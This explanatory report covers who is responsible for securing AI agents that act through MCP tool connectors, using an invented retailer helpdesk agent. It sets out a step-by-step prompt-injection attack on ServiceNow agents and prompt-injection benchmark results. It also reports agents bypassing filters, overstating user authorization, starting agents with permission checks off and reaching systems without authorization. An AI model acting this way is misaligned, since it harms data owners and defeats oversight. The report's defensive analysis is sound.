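# Who Is Responsible for the Security of AI Agents That Act Through Enterprise Tool Connectors

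## What is a tool connector, and which parties stand around it?

A tool connector is software that lets an AI agent read from or act on another system, such as a ticketing system, a database or an email service. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it choose and carry out actions through such tools. Companies use agents to look up orders, correct records and answer customers, which used to require an employee working across several programs.

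Responsibility for security is harder to assign here than in an ordinary business application because so many parties supply a piece. One company trains the model. Another may sell the product that runs the agent, and a third may write the connector. The team that holds the data often had no part in choosing any of them. If the agent shows a record to the wrong person, or changes one it should have left alone, more than one of these parties may have been able to prevent it.

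Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent discover and call the tools a connector offers. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and later gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. By May 2026 it had become the de facto standard for communication among AI services, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted it, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*.

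### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, the surrounding software sends it a user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with either an answer or structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The software reads this proposal, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, usually as text, and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or the task needs a person's input.

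Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that files travel expenses. When the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent, which does not know the cap, may pause to ask whether it should fetch the company's policy before trying again, even though nobody scripted that step. Anthropic identifies four components behind such behaviour: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach.

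A weakness in any one of the four can undermine the others. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker exploiting a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. Anthropic sells models and has an interest in spreading responsibility, but Liu reaches much the same position from outside the industry in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 United Nations University report. Liu defines the harness more broadly, as the runtime software that turns model output into tool calls, approvals and records, and argues that institutions should evaluate a deployed agent's model and harness together. Part of the evidence is WildClawBench, a benchmark of agent performance in which results change when the harness changes but the tasks and workspace stay fixed. Liu's security argument rests on a separate observation that risks arise where model output leads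 to external action, and training the model addresses only the output.

The software around the model connects to the database using credentials that somebody issued, so the model itself needs no password. What the agent can access therefore depends on those credentials and on the code that uses them. Tool results reach the model as text alongside the user's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions contained in text it should treat only as data.

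### A helpdesk agent

This report uses one invented example throughout. An online retailer gives its support staff a helpdesk agent. A staff member types a request such as "find out why the customer in ticket 4821 cannot sign in". The agent reads the ticket, queries the customer database, finds that the account locked after several failed sign-in attempts, and resets it.

It does this through three connectors, each made by a different party. The ticketing connector comes from the vendor of the agent platform, the product that runs the agent. The database connector is an open-source package from a third party, which the retailer's IT department installed on its own servers. The retailer's developers wrote the connector that resets accounts.

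### One exchange over the protocol

In MCP's terminology, the application that contains the model loop is the host, which here is the agent platform. The host contains one client for each connector, and the connector itself is an MCP server.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the exchange as two requests. The client first asks the ticketing connector to list its tools. The connector returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it accepts. One tool might fetch a ticket by its number. The host gives these descriptions to the model. When the model proposes using that tool with the number 4821, the client sends the second request, a call containing the tool's name and the argument. The connector fetches the ticket and returns its contents as text, which the client passes to the model. The connector reports many failures the same way.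 If the model supplies a date in the wrong format, for example, the connector returns an error message that the model can read, so that it can correct the date and retry.

This description follows the current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026; the maintainers plan to release the next one on 30 March 2027. Older accounts of MCP describe an opening handshake and a session for later requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both. Each request is now independent. If a connector needs to link calls, for example to keep a database transaction open, it returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. A connector that knows who its callers are should still check the caller's authority on every call, rather than accept the identifier as proof of it.

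Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a connector should see neither the whole conversation nor the other connectors. This is good for privacy, but it also means that the retailer's database connector receives a query without the ticket that prompted it, so it cannot check whether the ticket justifies the query. Only the host has both, and the same document makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and handling users' authorization decisions.

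### What connectors can read and change

Ticketing connectors attach an agent to products such as Jira, Linear or Intercom. They typically read tickets, along with their comments and customer details, and can post replies, reassign tickets or close them. Much of the text they deliver comes from outside the company. Anyone who can open a support ticket with the retailer can send text to its agent.

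With a database connector, the breadth of the tool matters most. The MCP specification includes a sample tool for Google's Spanner database that takes a region and a query, which the model writes in SQL, the usual language for database commands. In principle, such a tool can read or alter anything its database account is allowed to, including tables unrelated to the ticket in hand. A narrower tool could accept a customer number and return only that customer's sign-in status. Both are database connectors and would look much alike in a product catalogue.

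Service connectors cover most of the rest: email, calendars, code repositories and account administration. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes connecting an agent to Google's Gmail connector, with tools that list labels, search message threads and create drafts. Metere worried that the host usually gives the model every tool a connector advertises by default, which might include one that deletes every message. He proposed a closed list of permitted tools for each connector. The NSA uses the example of the connector for GitHub, the code-hosting service. When a user grants it blanket access, its tools may read and write across both private and public repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private material into a public repository without the user's knowledge.

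Least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs, is the standard answer to such broad access. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses MCP, advises developers to limit a connector's token to what its tools require and to separate the paths for reading from those for writing. GitHub's own agentic workflows follow this pattern by running the connector read-only and sending changes through a separate job with its own permissions. In the helpdesk example, the agent needs to read one customer's record and reset one account at a time, but not to export the customer table or reset an administrator's account.

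Each connector may seem minor when someone adds it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a hypothetical product manager who, for convenience, links an agent to a data warehouse, Linear, Jira, email and the support system. The agent now connects systems that outsiders could not reach directly. An engineer once had to study both systems and write the integration to create such a link, but with MCP an employee can often do it alone. The Agentic AI Foundation reports a similar pattern among programmers, who at many companies had attached a dozen connectors to their coding agents before the platform team could ask about them.

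### What the protocol settles about authorization

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides what that caller may do. MCP follows the web's convention for distinguishing authentication failures from authorization failures. A connector should return status code 401 if the caller's access token is missing or invalid, and 403 if the token is valid but lacks the necessary permission.

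Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a connector may not ask for a token at all. Connectors that support authorization over the web should follow OAuth 2.1, a draft standard under which an authorization server issues the client a limited token, so that the client never handles the user's password. The connector must verify that each token was meant for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that the connector must not forward that token to the system behind it, which requires a separate token. A connector that runs as a local program takes its credentials from its machine's settings.

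These rules specify how a caller presents a token and how a connector checks it. Whoever builds and configures the system decides what each caller may access. The specification requires connectors to "implement proper access controls" but does not define "proper", and it treats the internal workings of the authorization server as out of scope. Nothing in it determines, for example, that a support worker using the retailer's database connector may see delivery addresses but not payment history. Metere adds that MCP does not determine which connectors a host may use, how sensitive the data sent to each may be, or which of a connector's tools are allowed, and that it creates no standard record of such decisions.

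The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a weaker requirement for human approval than it first appears. Its overview page says hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but that "must" is in lower case, and the same page makes the word binding only in capitals. The page on tools uses a capitalised "should" for having a human who can refuse a call, which in standards language permits exceptions for good reason. An agent platform could therefore let the helpdesk agent reset accounts without asking anyone and still arguably conform. The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

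The NSA found that many MCP implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those with it often do not distinguish read permission from permission to create, update or delete. Errico and colleagues cite a scan in which the security firm Knostic found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication. Both accounts predate the July 2026 specification, which tightened several checks on tokens but kept authorization optional.

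Sources disagree about how far the protocol is at fault. The NSA calls the design underspecified. Metere, who proposes an extension to fill the gaps, regards them as outside MCP's chosen scope. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, sees little that is new, since companies already run OAuth systems and can extend their existing practices to agents. Tabata is right that companies can reuse their OAuth systems, but these suit the helpdesk agent better than an agent that runs overnight with nobody present. The maintainers acknowledge in the November roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026) that authorization is still designed for a person with a browser who can give consent, and that existing connectors rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. An optional extension, which the Model Context Protocol blog lists as stable, lets a company grant access to connectors centrally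 through its own identity system, though the company still has to decide who should get that access.

### The parties and their duties

Tabata counts a user, a host, clients, connectors, authorization servers and the databases or services behind them in a typical deployment, often across several organisations. Those are mostly pieces of software. The people and companies behind them, in the helpdesk example, are these:

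| Party | In the helpdesk example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The AI company that trains and releases the model | The model's training and its behaviour when it meets hostile text |
| Agent platform | A vendor's hosted product, which the retailer's IT department administers | Identity, logging, the tool catalogue and policy settings |
| Connector providers | The platform vendor (tickets), an open-source project (database), the retailer's developers (account resets) | The tools on offer and the checks in the connector's code |
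| Deploying organisation | The retailer | The choice of suppliers and the decision to use an agent at all |
| Application owner | The manager of support systems | The agent's purpose, instructions, connectors and approval steps |
| Data owners | The customer-records team (database and accounts) and the support department (tickets) | Who may use each store, and for what |
| Users | Support staff | The requests they make and the actions they approve |

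One organisation can fill several rows. The retailer is both the deploying organisation and a connector provider, and its IT department runs a database connector written by an open-source project. If that connector has a flaw, the project can publish a corrected version, but only the retailer can install it. Customers are not in the table because they control no part of the system, although they write the tickets and bear much of the harm if their records leak.

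The responsible party does a piece of work, the accountable party answers for its being done, and the legally liable party is the one a court or regulator can order to pay or put things right. Suppose the helpdesk agent should have read-only access to the customer database. A database administrator sets up the account and is responsible for its permissions. The application owner is accountable for the agent having no more access than it needs, even if the owner has never touched the database. If the account mistakenly allows changes and an attacker uses it to alter orders, the affected customers will probably seek a remedy from the retailer, however it assigned these roles internally. The retailer may try to recover its losses from a supplier, but whether it can will depend partly on their contract. An open-source project will usually have disclaimed liability in its licence.

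## Why can the model not be left to enforce access limits?

A company that wants to keep its agent away from payment records can write that rule into the model's instructions, or it can give the agent a database account that cannot read them. The instruction is quicker to write and easier to change, and models usually follow such instructions. The restricted account works every time, even when someone tries to persuade the model to break the rule. How far a company can rely on an instruction depends on how often models break access rules and on whether perfect obedience would be enough.

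### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone with less authority tricks into acting for them. Suppose one of the retailer's customers files a ticket asking the helpdesk agent to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply. The customer has no account on the database, but the agent does, so if the agent complies, the database receives a valid query from an authorized caller and returns the address.

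Conventional programs can be confused deputies too, but their programmers can usually find where the program accepts a file name or record number from a requester and add a check of that requester's own rights. A language model has no such point, because it has to infer from the text itself which parts carry authority. Developers train models to resist instructions hidden in tool results, but Anthropic (2026), replying to questions about agent security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), conceded that an agent cannot reliably tell such instructions from legitimate tool output.

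### A ticket that recruits a second agent

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published a demonstration on Now Assist, the agent product of ServiceNow, whose software companies use to handle IT tickets. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. A categorising agent reads incident tickets and summarises them. A record-management agent can read, create and update tickets and related records. Costello also set up an attacker's account, which could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. The attack went as follows:

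1. The attacker filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it.
2. The administrator set the categorising agent to work on that ticket.
3. The instructions called for work beyond the categorising agent's own tools, so ServiceNow's software found the record-management agent and passed the work on.
4. The record-management agent copied the description of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

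ServiceNow's built-in protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Its access control lists (ACLs) were too. These record which users or groups may read or change an item, and they worked correctly at every step. When the attacker tried to open the restricted ticket directly, the ACL blocked the attempt. When the agents requested the same ticket, the ACL allowed it, because Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, and the administrator was allowed to read it. The administrator could also edit the attacker's ticket, and the attacker could read it. An ACL controls who may open an item but not where its contents go afterwards, so the restricted ticket's ACL no longer protected the sensitive text once the agent had copied it into the attacker's ticket.

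The agents could have refused only if they had recognised that the request came from the ticket's author, not the administrator, and that this author could not open the other ticket. ServiceNow's platform records who wrote each ticket and who can open it. Access lists do not record whether the administrator wanted the copy, so a model can only guess.

The damage could have been worse. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the attacker's account the administrator role and, on a system with outgoing email, to send record contents outside the company.

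Three defaults let the agents find each other. The available language models, including ServiceNow's default, could discover other agents. Agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each newly published agent was discoverable unless somebody changed the setting. According to AppOmni, the attack works only if the tools run autonomously, because in supervised mode the administrator sees each action before it happens. One ServiceNow property makes all of an agent's tools autonomous if any of them is, but it is off by default.

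ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and revised its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello agreed that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior", as he told The Hacker News, but he did not find that reassuring. Customers therefore had no patch to install, unlike with BodySnatcher, a separate flaw in ServiceNow's code. Instead, their administrators had to put agents with different duties in separate teams and turn on supervision for tools that change records or send email.

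AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this sort of attack, and Costello ran the demonstration on a system he had configured himself, so it shows that the attack is possible but is little evidence of how often it happens. It does help to assign responsibility. Customers control the settings, but ServiceNow chose the defaults, and AppOmni found that most users and even administrators did not know the components linking the agents existed. It is hard to hold administrators responsible for a connection that the product made without notifying them. Customers have less of an excuse now that the documentation describes the risk, but ServiceNow could still remove much of the danger by making agents undiscoverable by default.

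### Three conditions for data theft

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to be able to read private data, read text that the attacker can influence, and put the data somewhere the attacker can see it. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the restricted ticket was the private data, the attacker's ticket contained the hostile text, and permission to edit that same ticket provided a way to show the data to the attacker.

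Data can leak without the agent sending it to the internet. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic described outgoing network traffic as the choke point for data leaving a system. That holds for an agent that browses the web or runs code, but a filter on ServiceNow's outgoing traffic would have detected nothing unusual, since the text only moved from one ticket to another. In the Supabase case, which involved a database connector, the data also leaked through a support ticket.

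Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 warns more broadly that any agent that can both read private data and act on a user's behalf is at risk. It adds that an attacker need not choose a target, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them. This broader warning is useful because the three conditions cover only data theft. An attacker who wants to delete records or gain an administrator's role does not need a way to send data out, only hostile text and an agent with a powerful enough tool.

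The retailer's helpdesk agent reads customers' tickets and the customer database, so it already meets two of the conditions. If its ticketing connector can post replies that customers see, it meets all three. No connector can detect this, because none has information about the others. The application owner chose this combination of connectors and can change it.

Removing one of the three conditions usually makes the agent less useful. The agent is useless without the tickets and of little use without the customer records, so the practical choice is to restrict the replies, perhaps by letting the agent draft them for staff to send. The owner also has to reassess the agent whenever somebody adds a connector. A harmless agent that summarises internal reports can meet all three conditions once it gains access to a shared mailbox, even if the reports and their permissions stay the same.

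### Access rules written into the prompt

Many application owners would like to enforce access limits by telling the model which tools it may use. Uppala (2026) tested this approach in *Prompts Don't Protect* with 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub and sorted into domains such as payments, analytics and identity. In each of 200 tasks, the model acted as an agent entitled to use one domain and received a request that called for a tool in another. Some requests named the forbidden operation outright, some implied it, some claimed special authority, and the rest began with a harmless step before asking for the forbidden one.

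Uppala ran every task under three conditions. In the first, the model received the tools of both domains without guidance. In the second, it received the same tools with a list of those it was permitted to use and a prohibition on all others. In the third, a proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model received the tool list. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model chose a forbidden tool.

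| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The figures from runs without instructions are weak evidence about obedience, because the models had no rule to break and a helpful model should use a payments tool when asked to make a payment. Uppala writes in the abstract that models chose forbidden tools in 48–68% of cases "even when explicitly instructed not to", but that range comes from the runs without instructions. It does show that a model will not work out the limits of its role for itself.

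The runs with a list of permitted tools are a fairer test of obedience, and in those runs the models chose a forbidden tool in 8, 23 and 74 of the 200 tasks. The design still inflates these numbers, because Uppala made a forbidden tool the most suitable one for every task and required the models to call a tool each time. A model could not reply that it lacked permission, so it could obey only by calling a permitted tool that did not fit the request.

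Uppala also ran a test in which the models could choose not to call a tool, including 100 requests that the permitted tools could not satisfy. With the list in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of those requests, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Haiku therefore looks much safer when it can decline, but it also completed only 19.3% of the legitimate requests in the same test, so part of this result may reflect a general tendency to avoid tools. Llama, which followed the list most often when it had to choose a tool, usually called one when it should have called none, though not necessarily a forbidden one.

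All three models are small and, by late 2026, some way behind the frontier, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for a current product. Uppala also tried only one wording of the prompt. Still, the same prompt produced failure rates from 4% to 37% across the three models, and newer models probably differ from one another too. An application owner who relies on a prompt therefore has to test it again whenever the model changes, and the model provider or the platform may change the model without asking.

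Even with the permitted tools listed, Haiku broke the rule in 22% of the tasks where the request claimed a special role or approval, such as that of the chief financial officer, compared with 12% where it only asked for the forbidden operation. Anthropic found that one of its newer models, Mythos 5.1, ignores explicit constraints less often than earlier ones, but accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. A model that sees only text cannot check such a claim, whereas the company's identity system can look up who is logged in.

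The zeros in the last column result from the proxy's design and do not measure the models' behavior. The proxy removes forbidden tools from the list and checks each call again before passing it on, so it blocks the call even if a model names a forbidden tool. The proxy took about 1.5 milliseconds per request on a single machine. Such components, called tool gateways, can enforce which tools an agent may use, but they do not stop it from misusing a tool it is allowed to have. ServiceNow's record-management agent needed to read and update tickets to do its job, so a proxy that checked only tool names would have let the attack through. Uppala also excludes from the proxy's protection cases where one agent hands work to another with broader permissions, which is close to what happened in the ServiceNow attack.

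### What a low success rate means over many attempts

Better models might still make the problem small enough to ignore, and the evidence on prompt injection gives that hope some support. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models released mostly in 2025. Contestants tried to make an agent take a harmful action by planting text in emails, files and web pages it would read. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the action and, in nearly all scenarios, did not reveal it in its final reply. Every model failed at times, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The security company Gray Swan led the study, and staff of several model developers and of government institutes in Britain and the United States took part.

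The contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger filing a ticket with the retailer would know neither, so the paper treats its success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, the requirement to hide the attack lowers the rates, because it excludes attacks that worked but left traces. It also makes the successes more troubling, because the retailer's employee who reads the agent's answer would have no reason to report anything.

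Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from the attacks in its competitions, and Anthropic published results from it in September 2026. Anthropic used a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they had worked on several models. Fable 5.1 followed the hostile instruction in 0.1% of single attempts. With 15 attempts per attacker, the rate rose to 1.0%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, after the version tested here. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

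Whether 0.1% is low depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the retailer receives 1,000 hostile tickets over a few years, each with a 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.4%, the single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark, the chance is about 98%.

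Independence is a strong assumption. The next table checks it against Anthropic's figures by comparing the measured success rate over 15 attempts with the rate the formula predicts.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

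The formula overestimates the attacker's success each time, though for Fable 5.1 rounding could account for the gap. The overestimate is much larger in another of Anthropic's tests, in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of all attempts. If those attempts had been independent and every scenario equally hard, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in practically all 40 scenarios, but it did so in only 27. Some situations are evidently far easier to attack than others, and making more attempts in a hard one does little to raise the chance of success.

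For the retailer, 63% is probably too high. If all 1,000 tickets contained the same text, and that text either always or never worked on the agent, the chance of any success would be 0.1%, but if one ticket worked, all 1,000 would. The expected number of successes is one in either case, because it depends only on the average rate. Attackers can also vary their text and learn from failures. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout their competition, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

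An attacker optimised for its targets can succeed far more often than these benchmark rates suggest. Gray Swan built a stronger automated attacker for the coding scenarios and optimised it on the same situations it would face in testing. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1. When Anthropic added probes that inspect tool results for hostile instructions before the model acts on them, the rate fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since real attackers rarely know the target so well and repeated attempts may expose them.

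When Anthropic's filters flag a request as possibly involving a cyberattack, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They did so with about 64% of requests in the stress test, and every successful attack came through the older model. A company that assesses only Fable 5.1 would therefore miss the part of the service that failed. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, which is encouraging, but the filters had already removed many of the most suspicious requests, and zero successes in 2,826 requests is still compatible with a true success rate of about one in a thousand.

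The published test closest to a helpdesk agent is more favourable. In the benchmark's tool-use scenarios, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 rounded to 0.0% even after 15 attempts. However, those attacks were not written to target Fable 5.1, and the adaptive tests in the same document cover coding and operating a computer through its screen, not business tools. Comparable figures can also be hard to find. When VentureBeat compared three model developers in early 2026, only one published success rates over repeated attempts.

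Model providers deserve credit for lowering these rates, and a company choosing a model should ask for the figures. But a provider can only make successful injections rarer. The damage from one depends on what the agent can reach, which the deploying organisation decides. Anthropic similarly told NIST that security designs which depend on perfect model behaviour will eventually fail. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, since this limits its responsibility for its model's mistakes, but the injection rates support the claim.

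### Harm without an attacker

All of this assumes that somebody is attacking the agent. In its reply to NIST, Anthropic gave three hypothetical examples in which nobody is:

- A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a certain person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes everything that fits either.
- An agent without access to email passes on a message by writing it into the description of a calendar invitation.
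- An agent with no access to the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, offer letters in shared storage and public information.

In the salary example, the access rule on the personnel system works, but other documents the agent was allowed to read still reveal the salary information. An employee could have pieced it together the same way, and the data owner had made a mistake by leaving offer letters in shared storage before any agent was used. The agent makes that mistake more serious because it can read the whole store in minutes and may combine the documents while doing an innocent task. A data owner who opens a store to agents therefore has to consider what somebody could infer from all the files together, as well as whether each file is sensitive.

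The calendar example weakens the three-condition test. Almost any tool that writes text where another person can read it can replace email as a way to send data out. An application owner who withheld the email connector would therefore be wrong to think that data could no longer leave, and a list of outbound channels based on connector names will miss some. In the email example, by contrast, the agent had the right permission but misunderstood the request. Here the model provider can help directly by training the model to ask for clarification. Anthropic says Claude does so on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice as often as in the simplest.

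Such cases also fall outside the usual processes for handling incidents. As Anthropic points out, the standard US definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that happen "without lawful authority" and endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. An agent that uses the calendar access its user gave it arguably has that authority. If the retailer's security team watches only for stolen passwords and unfamiliar connections, it will not be looking for an agent that is logged in properly but doing the wrong thing.

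Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real systems. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a website when it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

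The same company had earlier disclosed four more serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had read in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

These were mostly tests, often with unusual tasks, and an agent that resets passwords has fewer occasions to improvise. Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary work, but rarely. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, fewer than one in 10,000 responses showed the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized, and in very rare cases starting further agents with permission checks switched off. Each time, the model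 was trying to finish the user's task. Anthropic also found that some of its training exercises had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and it removed those exercises from later training. Only a model provider can find and correct a fault like that, and until it does, every company using the model depends on its own systems to reject the guesses.

Unlike its customers, Anthropic can retrain its model. Yet its response to the October findings included a measure that any deploying organisation could take. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

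## Whose permissions does the agent use?

An agent may query a database with the credentials of the employee who made the request, with those of an account that all users of the application share, or with its own. This choice determines how much an attacker gains from a successful prompt injection and whether anyone can later find out who made each request.

### Three ways to connect an agent

Under delegated access, the agent acts with the permissions of the user who invoked it. The support worker signs in, and the database applies that worker's limits to the agent's queries. A service account is a non-human account with its own fixed permissions. The retailer's IT department might create one called "helpdesk" and store its password in the database connector's settings, so every query uses that account no matter who is typing. An agent identity belongs to one agent, and administrators can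 give it permissions, trace it and disable it separately.

| | Delegated access | Shared service account | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the database receives | The worker's identity, ideally with the agent's | The name "helpdesk" | The agent's identity |
| What its log records | Which worker made the query, ideally through which agent | "helpdesk", for every worker | Which agent made the query, but not for whom |
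| Who can revoke access | The worker, by withdrawing consent, or the identity team | The database administrator, for all users at once | The identity team, for that agent alone |

The application owner can choose any of these arrangements that the connector provider has built. The data owner can refuse an arrangement, for example by declining to issue a shared account.

Giving an agent its own identity does not by itself limit it to data the user may see. If the retailer gives the helpdesk agent an identity with access to every table and lets all support staff use the agent, they can reach as much data as they could through a shared account. The retailer gains only a clearer log and an easier way to shut the agent off. A separate identity suits an agent that runs overnight, when there is no user whose permissions it could use.

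For an agent that does have a user, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent's identity with access delegated by the user. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and its authors work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. In its scheme, each access token names the user and the agent in separate fields, and the target system must take both into account. The log must record both, along with the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time.

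NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the agency's identity specialists, describes users giving an agent their own password as a common pattern. This shortcut resembles delegation, but the target system cannot distinguish the agent from the user, and the user cannot cut off the agent without changing the password.

### The effective-permission rule

Let *U* be everything the user may do, *A* everything the agent has permission to do, and *T* everything the task needs. Under good delegation, the agent's effective permission is the overlap of all three:

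*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Under a shared service account, *E* is whatever the account may do, whoever asks.

Suppose the retailer's database has 40 tables, and the service account can read all of them. A support worker is allowed to read three: customer profiles, sign-in events and orders. The helpdesk agent's own permissions cover those three plus deliveries and fraud flags, because some of its other users work on those. Finding out why a customer cannot sign in requires only profiles and sign-in events. The table below shows how many database tables the agent can read, depending on which limits the system enforces and who invokes it.

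| Limits enforced | Support worker (may read 3) | Administrator (may read 40) |
|---|---|---|
| User, agent and task | 2 | 2 |
| User and agent | 3 | 5 |
| User only | 3 | 40 |
| Shared service account | 40 | 40 |

The customer who wrote the ticket isn't allowed to read any tables. If hostile text in that ticket takes over the agent, the customer gains indirect access to as many tables as the relevant cell shows. When a support worker uses the agent, most of the protection comes from running it with the worker's own permissions, but doing the same for an administrator gives no protection, and the permissions granted to the agent itself matter much more.

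Each limit has a different owner. The data owner decides what each worker may read. The application owner decides, with the data owner's agreement, what the agent may do. The task limit is the hardest to enforce, because someone has to translate a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this translation to happen before the agent asks for access, but their draft does not explain how to do it.

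In practice, even the agent's own limit is often missing. Okta, which sells identity products, examined several connectors that software vendors host for their customers. It reports in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025) that agents received the same access as the users who authorized them. With Atlassian's connector, for instance, an administrator could not let agents edit wiki pages while barring them from changing tickets.

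The rule can also slow support down. Suppose a customer cannot sign in because the fraud team has blocked the account. The explanation is in the fraud-flags table, which the agent may read but the support worker may not. Under delegation, the database rejects the query and the worker has to refer the ticket to the fraud team. With a service account, the agent would get the answer at once. The refusal enforces the data owner's decision, but support staff may well report it as a fault, and the application owner will be tempted to fix it with a broader account. If the decision is wrong, the data owner should change it for the workers concerned.

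### Granting access with OAuth

Suppose the worker wants to let the helpdesk agent use the ticketing connector, which the platform vendor hosts. Under Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, the OAuth process works as follows:

1. The agent platform calls the connector without a token. The connector refuses, tells the platform where to find the authorization server, and should list the scopes the request requires. A scope is a named permission, such as reading tickets.
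2. The platform opens a browser page at the authorization server. Its request states the scopes it wants and the connector it wants to use them with.
3. The worker signs in and consents. The authorization server sends a temporary code back through the browser.
4. The platform exchanges the code for an access token. It also proves that it is the program that started the process, so that somebody who intercepts the code cannot redeem it.
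5. The platform sends the token with every call. The connector checks that it is the token's audience, meaning the service the token is for, and that the token has not expired.

The connector provider defines the scopes, the platform decides which ones to request, and the worker decides whether to consent. If the provider offers only one scope that covers everything, the worker must grant full access or none. The operator of the authorization server, which may be the retailer or the connector's vendor, sets the token's lifetime.

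Under MCP, platforms should request only the scopes they need, but permissions can still accumulate. When a call fails because the token lacks a scope, the platform should request a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before, so that the agent keeps the permissions it still needs. After a month of varied tickets, the token may cover everything any of them required, unless the platform drops scopes when a task ends.

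The Model Context Protocol's security rules recommend short-lived access tokens because a thief can use a stolen token until it expires. However, the platform may also hold a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking the worker again. A ten-minute expiry therefore limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token, but not how long the agent keeps its access.

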